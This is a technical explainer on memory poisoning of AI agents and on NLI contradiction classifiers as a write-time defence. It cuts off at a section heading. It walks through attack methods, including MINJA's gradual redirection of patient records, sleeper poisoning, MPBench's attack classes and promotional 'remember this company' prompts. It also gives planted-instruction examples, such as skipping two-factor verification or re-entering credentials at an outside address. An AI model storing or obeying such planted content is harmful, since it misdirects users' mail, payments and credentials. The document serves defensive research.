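# Contradiction checks with natural-language-inference classifiers as a defence against poisoned agent memory

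## How false statements get into an agent's long-term memory

A large language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It can use what a user tells it only while the words are in its context window, the text it can read at one time. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email client or a web browser. To make agents useful over months, developers add persistent memory, which is text that the agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. This memory typically holds the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions.

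Attackers can also use the store for memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store content that later steers its answers or actions as they wish. One defence, called a conflict gate, compares each candidate (a statement proposed for storage but not yet accepted) with reference statements that the operator already trusts, such as company policies or source documents. A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, scores each pair, and the agent refuses the candidate when the contradiction score is high. The gate can only stop poison that reaches it and contradicts a reference statement, so its value depends heavily on what attackers plant and how they get it into memory.

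### One statement, from inbox to action

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants that read their users' mail. In one case, the attacker writes to the user and claims that a colleague has a new email address. The message triggers the agent, which stores it as a summary, a few extracted facts, a record of useful steps or the exact text, depending on the agent's design. The agent then tags the entry and links it to related ones. Nothing visibly goes wrong until the user asks the agent to write to the colleague. The agent then searches its memory, finds the new address and sends the mail to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it took effect later about 60% of the time.

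Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the same path into two equations. Let M be the store, U the input in the first session (the user's request plus any attached document), W the memory writer, R the retrieval mechanism and G the language model that produces the response. Then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

and in a later session, with a new input U′,

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

In this setting, the attacker controls only part of U. For the attack to succeed, the false statement must appear in the output of the writer W and then in the output of R, and the response y must follow it. A conflict gate between W and the store receives W's output, and may never receive the attacker's own words. For example, W can turn a command hidden in a document into an ordinary sentence about the user before it reaches the gate.

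Products differ in how they write and retrieve memories. In some assistants, the model that talks to the user also calls a tool to save memories. In others, a separate memory manager, such as the open-source Mem0, processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. Many systems retrieve the entries whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are closest to the request. Others use a second model to choose entries, and some load every stored memory into the context window, so a poisoned entry is included even if it doesn't resemble the request.

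### What access each route requires

The most demanding route for an attacker is to edit the memory store directly. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes the attacker can do this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeds more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the store poisoned. An entry planted this way bypasses the agent's memory-write step, so checks placed at that step don't examine it.

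Planting a false statement through user turns requires less of an attacker. If several people share one memory, the attacker can be one of them. Otherwise, the attacker has to get the real user to submit the statement, for instance by getting them to paste a prompt or click a link that fills one in.

An attacker can use documents and web pages without an account or any contact with the agent, by publishing or sending something and waiting for the agent to read it. Attacks through tool outputs are similar, and require control over some message, file or service from which a tool returns text. *Is it my preference?* (2026) shows that ordinary social-media posts by other people can be enough for an attack, because the agent stores them as its own user's preferences. A GPT-5.6-Luna model that screened the posts rated them benign in all five scenarios.

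False statements can also enter memory through the agent's own summaries. Agents condense long histories into memory, and the condensed text may include whatever an outsider put in the history. The attacker only needs to have text in the context when the agent writes a summary. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an attacker can trigger a summary by making that text long enough.

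*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared routes for poisoning agent memory, using 1,227 hand-validated cases and ten language models. With no defence, the agents gave the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of cases on average. Poison that arrived in tool results or in messages from other agents did more damage than poison in user input, so monitoring only user input would miss the more harmful routes.

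### Three kinds of poison

An embedded instruction is a command placed in material that the agent should only read. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page contains a command to remember, for future sessions, that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification.

A false fact commands nothing. It asserts something untrue about the world or the user, like the colleague's new email address.

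A policy-contradicting statement conflicts with one of the operator's rules. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any payment above $10,000, the candidate memory "The finance director may approve payments above $10,000 alone" contradicts that policy.

A text can belong to more than one kind, but the distinction matters for a contradiction check because the check compares statements. A bare command is neither true nor false, so it can't contradict anything. The check can work only if the memory writer has turned the command into an assertion, and even then it may not find a contradiction. For example, "The user prefers to skip verification" is compatible with "verification is mandatory", since people often dislike what they have to do.

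The check can catch a false fact only if a reference statement covers the same matter. If the colleague's real address is on file, a false one contradicts it, but so does an honest change of address. The defence is best suited to statements that contradict policy, because the rule they break exists by definition. Even then, the operator has to have written the rule down, and the gate has to find it.

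Poisoned text can also imitate a policy without contradicting one. Dash and colleagues describe a network document that presents re-entering one's credentials at an outside address as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. An agent will save this as policy, and a contradiction check will find no conflict unless a reference statement names the proper login page or forbids outside ones. Official framing seems to work very well on agents. The attack in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) used a document made to look like an internal compliance memo, and the agents saved its content in all 2,520 attack runs. The runs differed only after recall, when some agents carried out the planted step and others did not.

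### MPBench: stored is one thing, acted on another

MPBench, published by Dash and colleagues in June 2026, is the broadest test so far of the ways false statements can get into an agent's memory. The attacker in the benchmark is an outsider who cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model the agent runs on.

They sort memory writes by what sets them off and what determines the content, and get four channels:

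- an explicit instruction, which the agent carries out as given;
- a standing rule in the system prompt (the developer's background instructions), such as one to keep anything relevant;
- compaction, in which the agent summarises its history when a limit is reached or a session ends;
- conversion of experience into procedure, in which the agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which takes in instructions and data as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably trace a passage to its source. Two are in the prompts, where the rules on what to keep are vague and the summarising prompts do not separate trusted from untrusted text. The other five are in the architecture. All sources share one context, outsiders can trigger compaction, nothing inspects new skills, and agents that refine their own skills reinforce a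 poisoned one each time it runs without error. Agents also typically have no check between the decision to write and the write itself, and a conflict gate would address this fifth weakness.

MPBench has six attack classes. Explicit command insertion embeds a plain instruction. Conditional command insertion embeds a command that takes effect later, when the user gives some routine "yes". Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim until the summariser treats it as important. Policy-conformant fact injection supplies false information of the kind the agent's retention rule favours. False precedent insertion supplies a made-up record of a past success, and skill-procedure insertion puts a bad step into a reusable skill. None of the classes depends on contradicting a stored rule, so MPBench has no separate figure for the kind of poison that a conflict gate suits best.

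The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases across seven types of task, run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a language-model judge checked the agent's memory store for the planted content. The agent then received a related request in a new session. Dash and colleagues define "attack success rate" as only the share of cases in which the agent stored the content, and "retrieval success rate" as the share of those stored entries that later influenced behaviour.

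| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Of those, influenced later behaviour | HERMES: stored | Of those, influenced later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
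| Skill procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class gives the share of attempts that worked from start to finish. The average across classes is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. For policy-conformant facts alone, the share is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES.

Since both agents ran the same model, the gap comes from their memory designs. HERMES has a looser retention rule, starts compacting at 2,200 characters, and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. So a false fact that has little effect on OpenClaw is a serious problem for HERMES, and results from testing a gate on one agent may not apply to another. The figures come from only one model, and for email, Slack and web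 browsing the tests supplied the poison as a labelled block of text beside the user's request instead of through a real tool call.

### Planting records through ordinary queries

An older attack, MINJA, did the most to show that outsiders can poison an agent's memory without direct access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. It assumes that the agent's users share one memory bank and that the agent looks up past queries, together with the reasoning that answered them, as examples for new ones.

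For example, an attacker might ask a medical agent normal questions about patient A, with added text suggesting that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons accordingly, answers from B's record and stores the exchange. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the added text, until the memory bank contains innocent-looking questions about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a real user asks about A, the agent retrieves these exchanges and follows the same reasoning to B's record. In the terms used above, this is a false fact, but a checker that expects tidy statements might miss it because it is embedded in a chain of reasoning.

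Across three agents and four datasets, Dong and colleagues planted their records in 98.2% of attempts, and the agents answered 76.8% of test queries with the attacker's reasoning (the attack success rate). This rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% on a shopping task. In a test that varied the number of benign queries in the memory bank, the rate on the same hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as that number rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on the other two datasets tested.

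Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) followed up on that weakness in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success dropped to about 6% and 0%. Success rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records per query instead of three. They conclude that the attack is much harder in realistic settings, which seems right for this setup. But they tested a single pair of patients and retrieved records by edit distance, a count of differing characters, whereas the original experiments mainly compared meanings. Their memory also already held correct records about the targeted patient, and an attacker could avoid competing with such records by choosing a subject the memory doesn't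 yet cover.

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes a later attack that needs one interaction, while MINJA needs several, and that targets a whole topic instead of one prescribed term.

### Sleeper poisoning and the delay before harm

Pulipaka and colleagues, in a paper from May 2026, study the delay between the storing of a false memory and its effect. In the attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, a document causes the assistant to store an invented memory about its user, which has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. Each of their 700 test cases pairs a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or code, with a false memory. In 500 cases the memory is meant to influence the assistant's opinions and manner, and in the other 200 the actions it takes with tools.

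The study tested six models and scored each stage separately. When the models wrote their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the behavioural memories and 91.5% of the action-related ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. Planted memories were retrieved at least 90% of the time when the later request was related to them, and 3 to 18% of the time when it was not. Once an action-related memory was in the context for a related request, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of cases.

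That last range is the most likely to be quoted, but Lin and colleagues warn that such a conditional rate "is not an end-to-end attack rate". Across all stages, Pulipaka and colleagues report rates of 41.0 to 73.9% for behaviour and 3.0 to 66.0% for actions, for related requests and with a separate model choosing the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the action-related poison, but it followed such a memory 60% of the time in tests where the memory was already in its context and bore on the request. Its protection came mostly from not storing the poison, which is some encouragement for putting a gate at the write stage.

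The attack also worked on live products, succeeding in 24 of 25 trials each on ChatGPT and Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These trials reused attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so they show that deployed assistants are vulnerable but provide little evidence of how often a new attack would work.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one poisoned tool result into a series of sessions and followed it through five memory systems. When they had not tuned the poison to the system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. Stored poison did not always have an effect. In one run, the memory system Graphiti kept the poison word for word, but a later search returned only extracted facts that omitted it.

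A poisoned memory entry could also lead to others. An agent that acted on it would write a record of that session, which would carry the false statement into a new entry. Any check on that new entry would then be examining text drawn from the agent's own work, one step further removed from the outside source.

A long benign history weakened the attack here too. After about 50 ordinary sessions, the attack affected at most 5.32% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. In Memora, however, 45% of runs still went wrong at least once. For an operator worried about a single misdirected payment, the share of runs matters more than the share of tasks.

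### Companies that plant recommendations

In February, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had tried to write promotional content into AI assistants' memories (Microsoft, 2026). Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies usually put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some had used a free software package marketed as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

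These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. Dash and colleagues report other incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

The wording of these prompts is a particular problem for a contradiction check. Each is an embedded instruction that leaves a favourable opinion in the agent's memory, such as that a firm is a good source on cryptocurrency or health. Hardly any organisation keeps a reference statement that would contradict such an opinion.

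## What a natural-language-inference classifier decides

A planted opinion about a company usually passes a conflict gate because it is neutral towards everything the gate compares it with. Like the other two NLI labels, neutral describes what the first text in a pair, the premise, implies about the second, the hypothesis. Take the premise "Payments above $10,000 need approval from two people" and three hypotheses:

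- "A payment of $25,000 needs more than one approver." This is entailment, because it must be true if the premise is.
- "The finance director is usually one of the two approvers." This is neutral, because the premise leaves it open.
- "The finance director may approve a $25,000 payment alone." This is contradiction, because it cannot be true if the premise is.

The labels are less strict than contradiction and entailment in formal logic. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) uses the conventional definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Similarly, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

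The neutral label covers every pair that is neither entailment nor contradiction. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), this includes both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs in which the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. Most unpoisoned memories are neutral towards most policies, so a conflict gate has to admit neutral candidates.

### Both sentences must describe the same situation

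Classifiers learn these labels from pairs that people have written and labelled. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the first large collection, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false caption. This caption is false only if both captions describe the same two dogs at the same moment.

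Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions largely to control for uncertainty about whether two sentences describe the same event. In their example, one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both describe the same boat and neutral if they describe different boats. Neither assumption works well for all text. If annotators never assume a shared event, only sweeping general claims can contradict each other, but if they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch, because no single event was both.

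MultiNLI, the other standard collection, extended the method to 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government documents and telephone calls. Its writers received a line of text and had to write something definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, expected disputes over whether two sentences referred to the same event, and were surprised to find few. Individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, almost the same rate as in SNLI.

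That agreement makes the dataset consistent, but it probably came from annotators all making the same assumption. A classifier trained on their labels has seen few pairs where the assumption fails, and a memory gate will produce such pairs constantly. For example, "The office opens at nine" contradicts "The office opens at ten" if the company has one office, but both memories may be correct if it has two.

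### From two texts to a contradiction score

Many NLI classifiers are cross-encoders, neural networks that take both texts as a single input. The input is a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a closing separator. The network can relate any word to any other across the separator, so it can compare "two people" in the rule with "alone" in the candidate. Embedding comparison instead encodes each text separately and mostly measures whether they share a topic.

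The last layer outputs three numbers called logits, one per label. A logit can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the three into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (e^z(entailment) + e^z(neutral) + e^z(contradiction))

Suppose the logits are −1.2, 0.4 and 2.1.

| Label | Logit z | e^z | Probability |
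|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| Contradiction | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.82 |
| Total | | 9.96 | 1.00 |

The contradiction score is 0.82, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the candidate and one with a threshold of 0.9 would admit it.

The score of 0.82 is the model's estimate of how well the contradiction label fits, given the kind of pairs in its training data, not the probability that the candidate is false. It also depends on the logits for the other two labels. If the neutral logit fell from 0.4 to −2.0 and the other two stayed the same, the contradiction score would rise to 0.95 without any further evidence of a conflict. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, even two unrelated texts must get one of the three labels.

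Other checkers use the same three probabilities differently. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) scores text for hallucination, meaning content that its source does not support, as one minus the entailment probability, which would be 0.97 here. This score is almost as high for a neutral pair as for a contradictory one, which suits a support gate. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) subtracts the highest contradiction probability across the source passages from the highest entailment probability, which gives −0.79 for this one pair. A threshold from one system therefore can't be reused in another unless both compute the score the same way.

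### Swapping the two texts

Entailment is directional. "The user flew to Lisbon on Monday" entails "The user travelled on Monday", but the reverse pair is neutral, because the user might have taken a train to Porto.

Contradiction should be symmetric, since if A rules out B then B rules out A, but models don't always label it that way. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) asked language models to label pairs of mathematical sentences in both orders, and about a tenth of the contradictions were no longer labelled as contradictions when the order was reversed. Trained classifiers aren't guaranteed to be symmetric either. They process the two positions differently, and their training data also differs by position, with SNLI premises averaging 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3.

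A gate's designer therefore has to choose which statement is the premise and which is the hypothesis. *A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection* (2025) uses both orders, with the other sentence as premise when it looks for support for a target sentence and the target as premise when it looks for contradictions. For a conflict gate, it is natural to use the reference statement as premise and the candidate as hypothesis, because the operator wants to know what the trusted text implies about the new one. Scoring both orders and keeping the higher contradiction score would catch more contradictions, but it would double the computation and block more legitimate candidates.

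### Contradiction is not falsity, violation or malice

A contradiction label means that two statements are unlikely both to be true, but it doesn't identify which one is wrong. Suppose an attacker has planted the memory "The supplier's account number ends in 4471", and the supplier's real number, ending in 2093, arrives a week later. If the gate treats stored memories as reference statements, it will reject the true number and keep the false one. A lie may also contradict nothing in the store. Neutral is the correct label for the lie "The supplier has moved its billing to a new company" if no stored memory concerns the supplier's billing.

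A report that someone broke a policy doesn't contradict the policy, because people sometimes break rules. For example, "The finance director approved a $40,000 payment alone last Tuesday" describes a violation of the two-person rule, and an auditor would want the agent to remember it. A classifier may well score it as a contradiction anyway, because it shares most of its wording with sentences that do contradict the rule.

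Two policies can also differ without conflicting. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) present a system that searches organisations' rulebooks for contradictory clauses. They count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. By this test, a leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff are compatible, because no employee is subject to both. The sentence that states a rule often doesn't name the group it applies to, and then a classifier that reads only the two sentences can't apply the test.

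Some apparent contradictions disappear with more information. In an example from Chan et al., Cassie hates coffee and buys coffee every day, which makes sense if she buys it for her colleagues. They also used 275 contested MultiNLI pairs that 100 people had relabelled. Contradiction was the most common label for these pairs, but on average only 62% of people chose it. A memory store full of short notes about a person's habits will contain many pairs like these.

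The classifier also receives no information about motive. Suppose the agent has stored "The user is allergic to peanuts", and the user later explains that the note was about her brother. The corrected memory, "The user is not allergic to peanuts", gets the same score whether she or an attacker submitted it.

### Near-certain scores for unrelated text

The most serious practical problem is that some classifiers give unrelated text high contradiction scores. In *Trustworthy RAG* (August 2026), Giri, Hasan and colleagues describe a system they built to screen documents for poison before a language model answers from them. Its NLI component was bart-large-mnli, a widely used classifier trained on MultiNLI. They observed that it gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. They report this as a reason for their design but don't give a rate, so the paper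 doesn't show how often unrelated text scores this high.

Even a low rate would ruin a gate that compares each candidate with everything the operator trusts. Suppose the gate rejects a candidate if any reference statement gives a score above the threshold, and an unrelated statement does so with probability q. With n unrelated statements and independent errors, the gate blocks a harmless candidate with probability

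1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1% and there are 100 statements, the gate blocks 63% of harmless candidates. Real errors would tend to cluster on the same candidates, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still grow with every policy the operator adds. A higher threshold would not help much. If related and unrelated pairs both score about 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 catches both and one of 0.995 misses both. The gate therefore needs a separate step to select pairs of statements that concern the same matter before it checks whether they conflict.

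Giri and colleagues dealt with the problem by counting only entailment, and ignoring contradiction scores, when checking the model's answer against the documents. This avoided flagging harmless documents, but the NLI check alone then caught none of the roughly 15 poisoned samples among the 100 in their main test, so detection depended on other signals.

The training data is a likely explanation. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages, mostly about something else, and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, with no attacker involved. They then trained a classifier on five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. It found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were correct. When they trained on SNLI alone, that share fell to 8%. In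 one of their examples, a claim about coal deposits in Wales is wrongly treated as contradicting a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place.

A gate should do better than these figures on random text, because Chen and colleagues sampled pairs that another NLI model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. The figures still show that classifiers trained on different datasets make the same error. Removing training pairs whose sentences shared few words, which probably depended most on the same-situation assumption, raised the share of contradiction labels that were correct from 16% to 20% but lowered the share of contradictions found from 92% to 85%.

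A classifier can score compatible statements as contradictory even when they are on related topics. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) searched companies' privacy policies for promises that their own stated practices undermine. He used a DeBERTa cross-encoder trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and sent 956 flagged pairs on related topics to a panel of three prompted language models. The panel unanimously rejected 562 pairs that the classifier had scored above 0.95. In one, American Airlines promised to keep personal data only as long as necessary and also described shredding paper documents. The contradiction score was 0.9999, though shredding is one way to keep the promise.

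The panel's verdicts can be wrong, however. In an earlier pilot, Brackin read 71 pairs that the classifier had flagged and found 45 real contradictions, while the panel dismissed 57 of the 71. Some of the classifier's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real contradictions.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

An operator can also skip the trained classifier and ask a general language model whether two statements contradict each other. Many defences called contradiction checks do this, and results for one method don't apply to the other.

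A trained classifier costs much less per request than a prompted model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of a million requests at $7 to $11 for small trained models and $463 to $2,702 for prompted ones. Those figures come from sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, so the ratio is only a guide for NLI. Prompting can still be affordable if few pairs need it. Brackin's run over 123 companies' policies cost about $8, including the extraction of more than 6,000 statements.

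Speed depends mostly on hardware. Faujdar and Kadvani ran a DeBERTa classifier with 184 million parameters on a laptop without a graphics processor, and it processed 3.9 pairs of statements a second. At that rate, comparing one candidate with 100 reference statements would take about 26 seconds. Sami and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to check 490 pairs in 73 seconds, or nearly seven a second, by sending ten requests at once. A classifier would run much faster on a server than on a laptop, but prompting a language model is already fast enough for a check that runs after a conversation ends.

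Prompted models have a clear advantage with long inputs. The DeBERTa classifier that Faujdar and Kadvani tested has a configured limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for both texts together. They used it to distinguish faithful summaries of documents from altered ones, and measured how often an altered summary got a more suspicious score than a faithful one, where 50% is chance. The result was 57% with the first 800 characters of the document as premise, 63% with 1,600, and 58% with 3,200, which took the input past the limit. Splitting the document into chunks and scoring them separately raised the result to 68%, but required about twenty times as many classifier calls. A one-sentence policy fits easily within the limit, but a policy together with its definitions and exceptions may be too long.

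Prompted models can now do the standard task well on short, clear, everyday sentences. Chan and colleagues tested 13 of them on MultiNLI pairs for which at least 80 of 100 people had chosen the same label. Accuracy ranged from 59% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 94% for Gemma 4 31B, and the three GPT-5.6 models scored 92 to 93%. Brackin reports that trained classifiers also exceed 90% on general benchmarks, but he cites a DeBERTa model that scored only 66% on a test about statute law.

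Company policies are closer to the legal case, and Sami and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. To create test cases, not attacks, they added contradictory clauses to two real collections of personnel policies, one from a local government (100 contradictions) and one from a university (50). They then gave the same preselected pairs to a trained classifier and several prompted models.

| Checker | Text it received | Government: found | Government: false alarms | University: found | University: false alarms |
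|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (trained) | Two clauses | 62 of 100 | 41 | 38 of 50 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 (prompted) | Two clauses | 81 of 100 | 29 | 43 of 50 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 (prompted) | Clauses and surrounding text | 76 of 100 | 5 | 43 of 50 | 6 |
| Phi-4 (prompted) | Two clauses | 92 of 100 | 214 | 50 of 50 | 506 |
| Phi-4 (prompted) | Clauses and surrounding text | 65 of 100 | 9 | 32 of 50 | 13 |

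GPT-5.1 beat the classifier even when both received only the two clauses, but adding the surrounding text did more to reduce false alarms. Policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next, and a model that receives both can tell that there is no conflict. A prompted model is not always better than the trained classifier. Phi-4, a small model, did worse because it called every pair a contradiction when it received only the two clauses. The classifier almost always missed conflicts over deadlines or over who has final authority, which also matters for the payment example.

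Prompted models also misjudge neutral pairs. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a prompted model to check new documents as they enter a store, much as a write gate would. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with no attacker, the model wrongly flagged as conflicts 31% of pairs where the evidence did not settle the claim and 11% of pairs where the evidence supported it. When the system first filtered its own documents for similarity, 95% of the flags were correct and the model found 79% of the conflicts.

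Trained classifiers have one structural security advantage over prompted models. They can output only three numbers, whereas a prompted model might follow a command hidden in the candidate it is judging. A system can combine the two by running the classifier first and sending only the pairs it flags to a prompted model. This reduces computation and false alarms, but the prompted model never receives the contradictions that the classifier misses. In Brackin's pilot, which compared whole passages instead of single statements, the panel confirmed 126 contradictions, 112 of which the classifier had scored too low to flag.

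## How a contradiction check screens a memory write

Most published memory systems store a statement without checking it first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes the validation of a write before it enters live memory as "barely a stage at all". Most of the 87 works it counts under validation only filter what the agent later retrieves.

The closest published design to a conflict gate comes from Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Before each update, their gate fetches a set of protected core facts and rejects the update if it contradicts them. With ΔM for the update, M_core for the protected facts and "⊨ ⊥" for "implies a contradiction", the rule is:

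if ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥, store nothing; otherwise store ΔM.

They propose NLI for the test but ran no experiments. An NLI classifier can't fully apply the formula, because the formula tests the update against all the core facts together, while the classifier scores one pair of texts at a time. Suppose the core facts are "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" and "Priya is not a manager". The update "Priya can approve a $900 refund by herself" conflicts with the two combined but with neither alone, so scoring it against each fact separately may miss the conflict.

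A working gate has to choose the pairs and turn their scores into a decision:

```
conflict_gate(text, context, references):
    for each claim in split(text, context):
        score = 0
        for each ref in retrieve(claim, references):
            score = max(score,
                        contradiction(premise=ref, hypothesis=claim),
                        contradiction(premise=claim, hypothesis=ref))
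        if score >= reject_threshold:     reject the claim
        else if score >= hold_threshold:  hold it for review, or ask the user
        else:                             store the claim
```

In this example, a shop's support agent has the reference statement "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval." After the agent reads a customer's email, its memory writer proposes this note: "Harlow Dental's last order arrived damaged. It has pre-approval for refunds up to $2,000. For other customers, staff can approve a $900 refund without a manager." In another session, a trainer tells the agent that a manager has to sign off on any refund over $500. The scores below are illustrative. The hold threshold is 0.6 and the reject threshold is 0.9.

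| Claim | Score with policy as premise | Score with claim as premise | Highest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can approve a $900 refund without a manager. | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | Reject |
| Harlow Dental has pre-approval for refunds up to $2,000. | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Store |
| A manager has to sign off on any refund over $500. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Store |

The gate blocks the direct contradiction and stores the harmless restatement. It also stores the claim about Harlow Dental. Neutral is a reasonable label for that claim, because a manager may have given the approval in advance. If no manager did, the agent now has a false memory that could lead it to pay out $2,000.

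### Splitting the text into claims

Without the split, the classifier would compare the policy with the whole note, most of which is about a dental practice. NLI classifiers mostly learn from single sentences, so the classifier could easily miss the conflict in the last sentence. Splitting also lets the gate reject one claim and keep the rest. Under Lam and colleagues' formula, a single contradiction discards the whole update, including the true claim that an order arrived damaged.

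Splitting the note into sentences isn't enough, because the second sentence, "It has pre-approval for refunds up to $2,000", doesn't name the customer. Neither the classifier nor a later reader can identify the customer from that sentence alone.

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, measured how much this kind of context matters. Their system, which they tested without an attacker, uses prompted language models to check chatbots' factual claims. It splits each reply into claims that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names and spelling out assumptions. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew. When they removed the earlier conversation from the splitting step, the system's accuracy at finding replies with unverifiable claims fell from 81.7% to 77.2%.

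Context mattered much more for finding contradictions. Lewis and colleagues used 500 dialogues, half of which included a speaker contradicting something they had said earlier. By default, the system compared each claim with a list of earlier claims, without giving the judging model the conversation itself. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of contradictions found.

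| Model | Split claims, no conversation | Split claims with conversation | Unsplit reply with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |

GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions without the conversation and 86% with it. In one example, the assistant's brother lives in the city according to one claim and out of town according to another, and only the conversation makes clear that both claims are about the same brother.

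GPT-5 did slightly better still without splitting, so a gate that prompts a strong model may not need this step, but a trained classifier does.

Adding context also creates a risk in a memory gate, because the context often includes the attacker's message. That message could supply a detail, such as a second brother, that makes a conflict disappear. The splitter is usually a prompted language model, so a command hidden in the text might influence it.

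A text can be correctly split into claims in more than one way. Lewis and colleagues' human annotators started from the same machine-made lists of claims and could edit them, and their final lists still differed somewhat (average F1 of 0.86). Models can also drop a claim when they split a text. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the sentence "The man is riding on the sidewalk" neutral as a whole, but judged that the premise entailed every part it had kept, having wrongly dropped one. A gate should therefore store the claims it has checked instead of the original text, or anything the splitter drops will enter memory unchecked.

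### Finding the statements to compare

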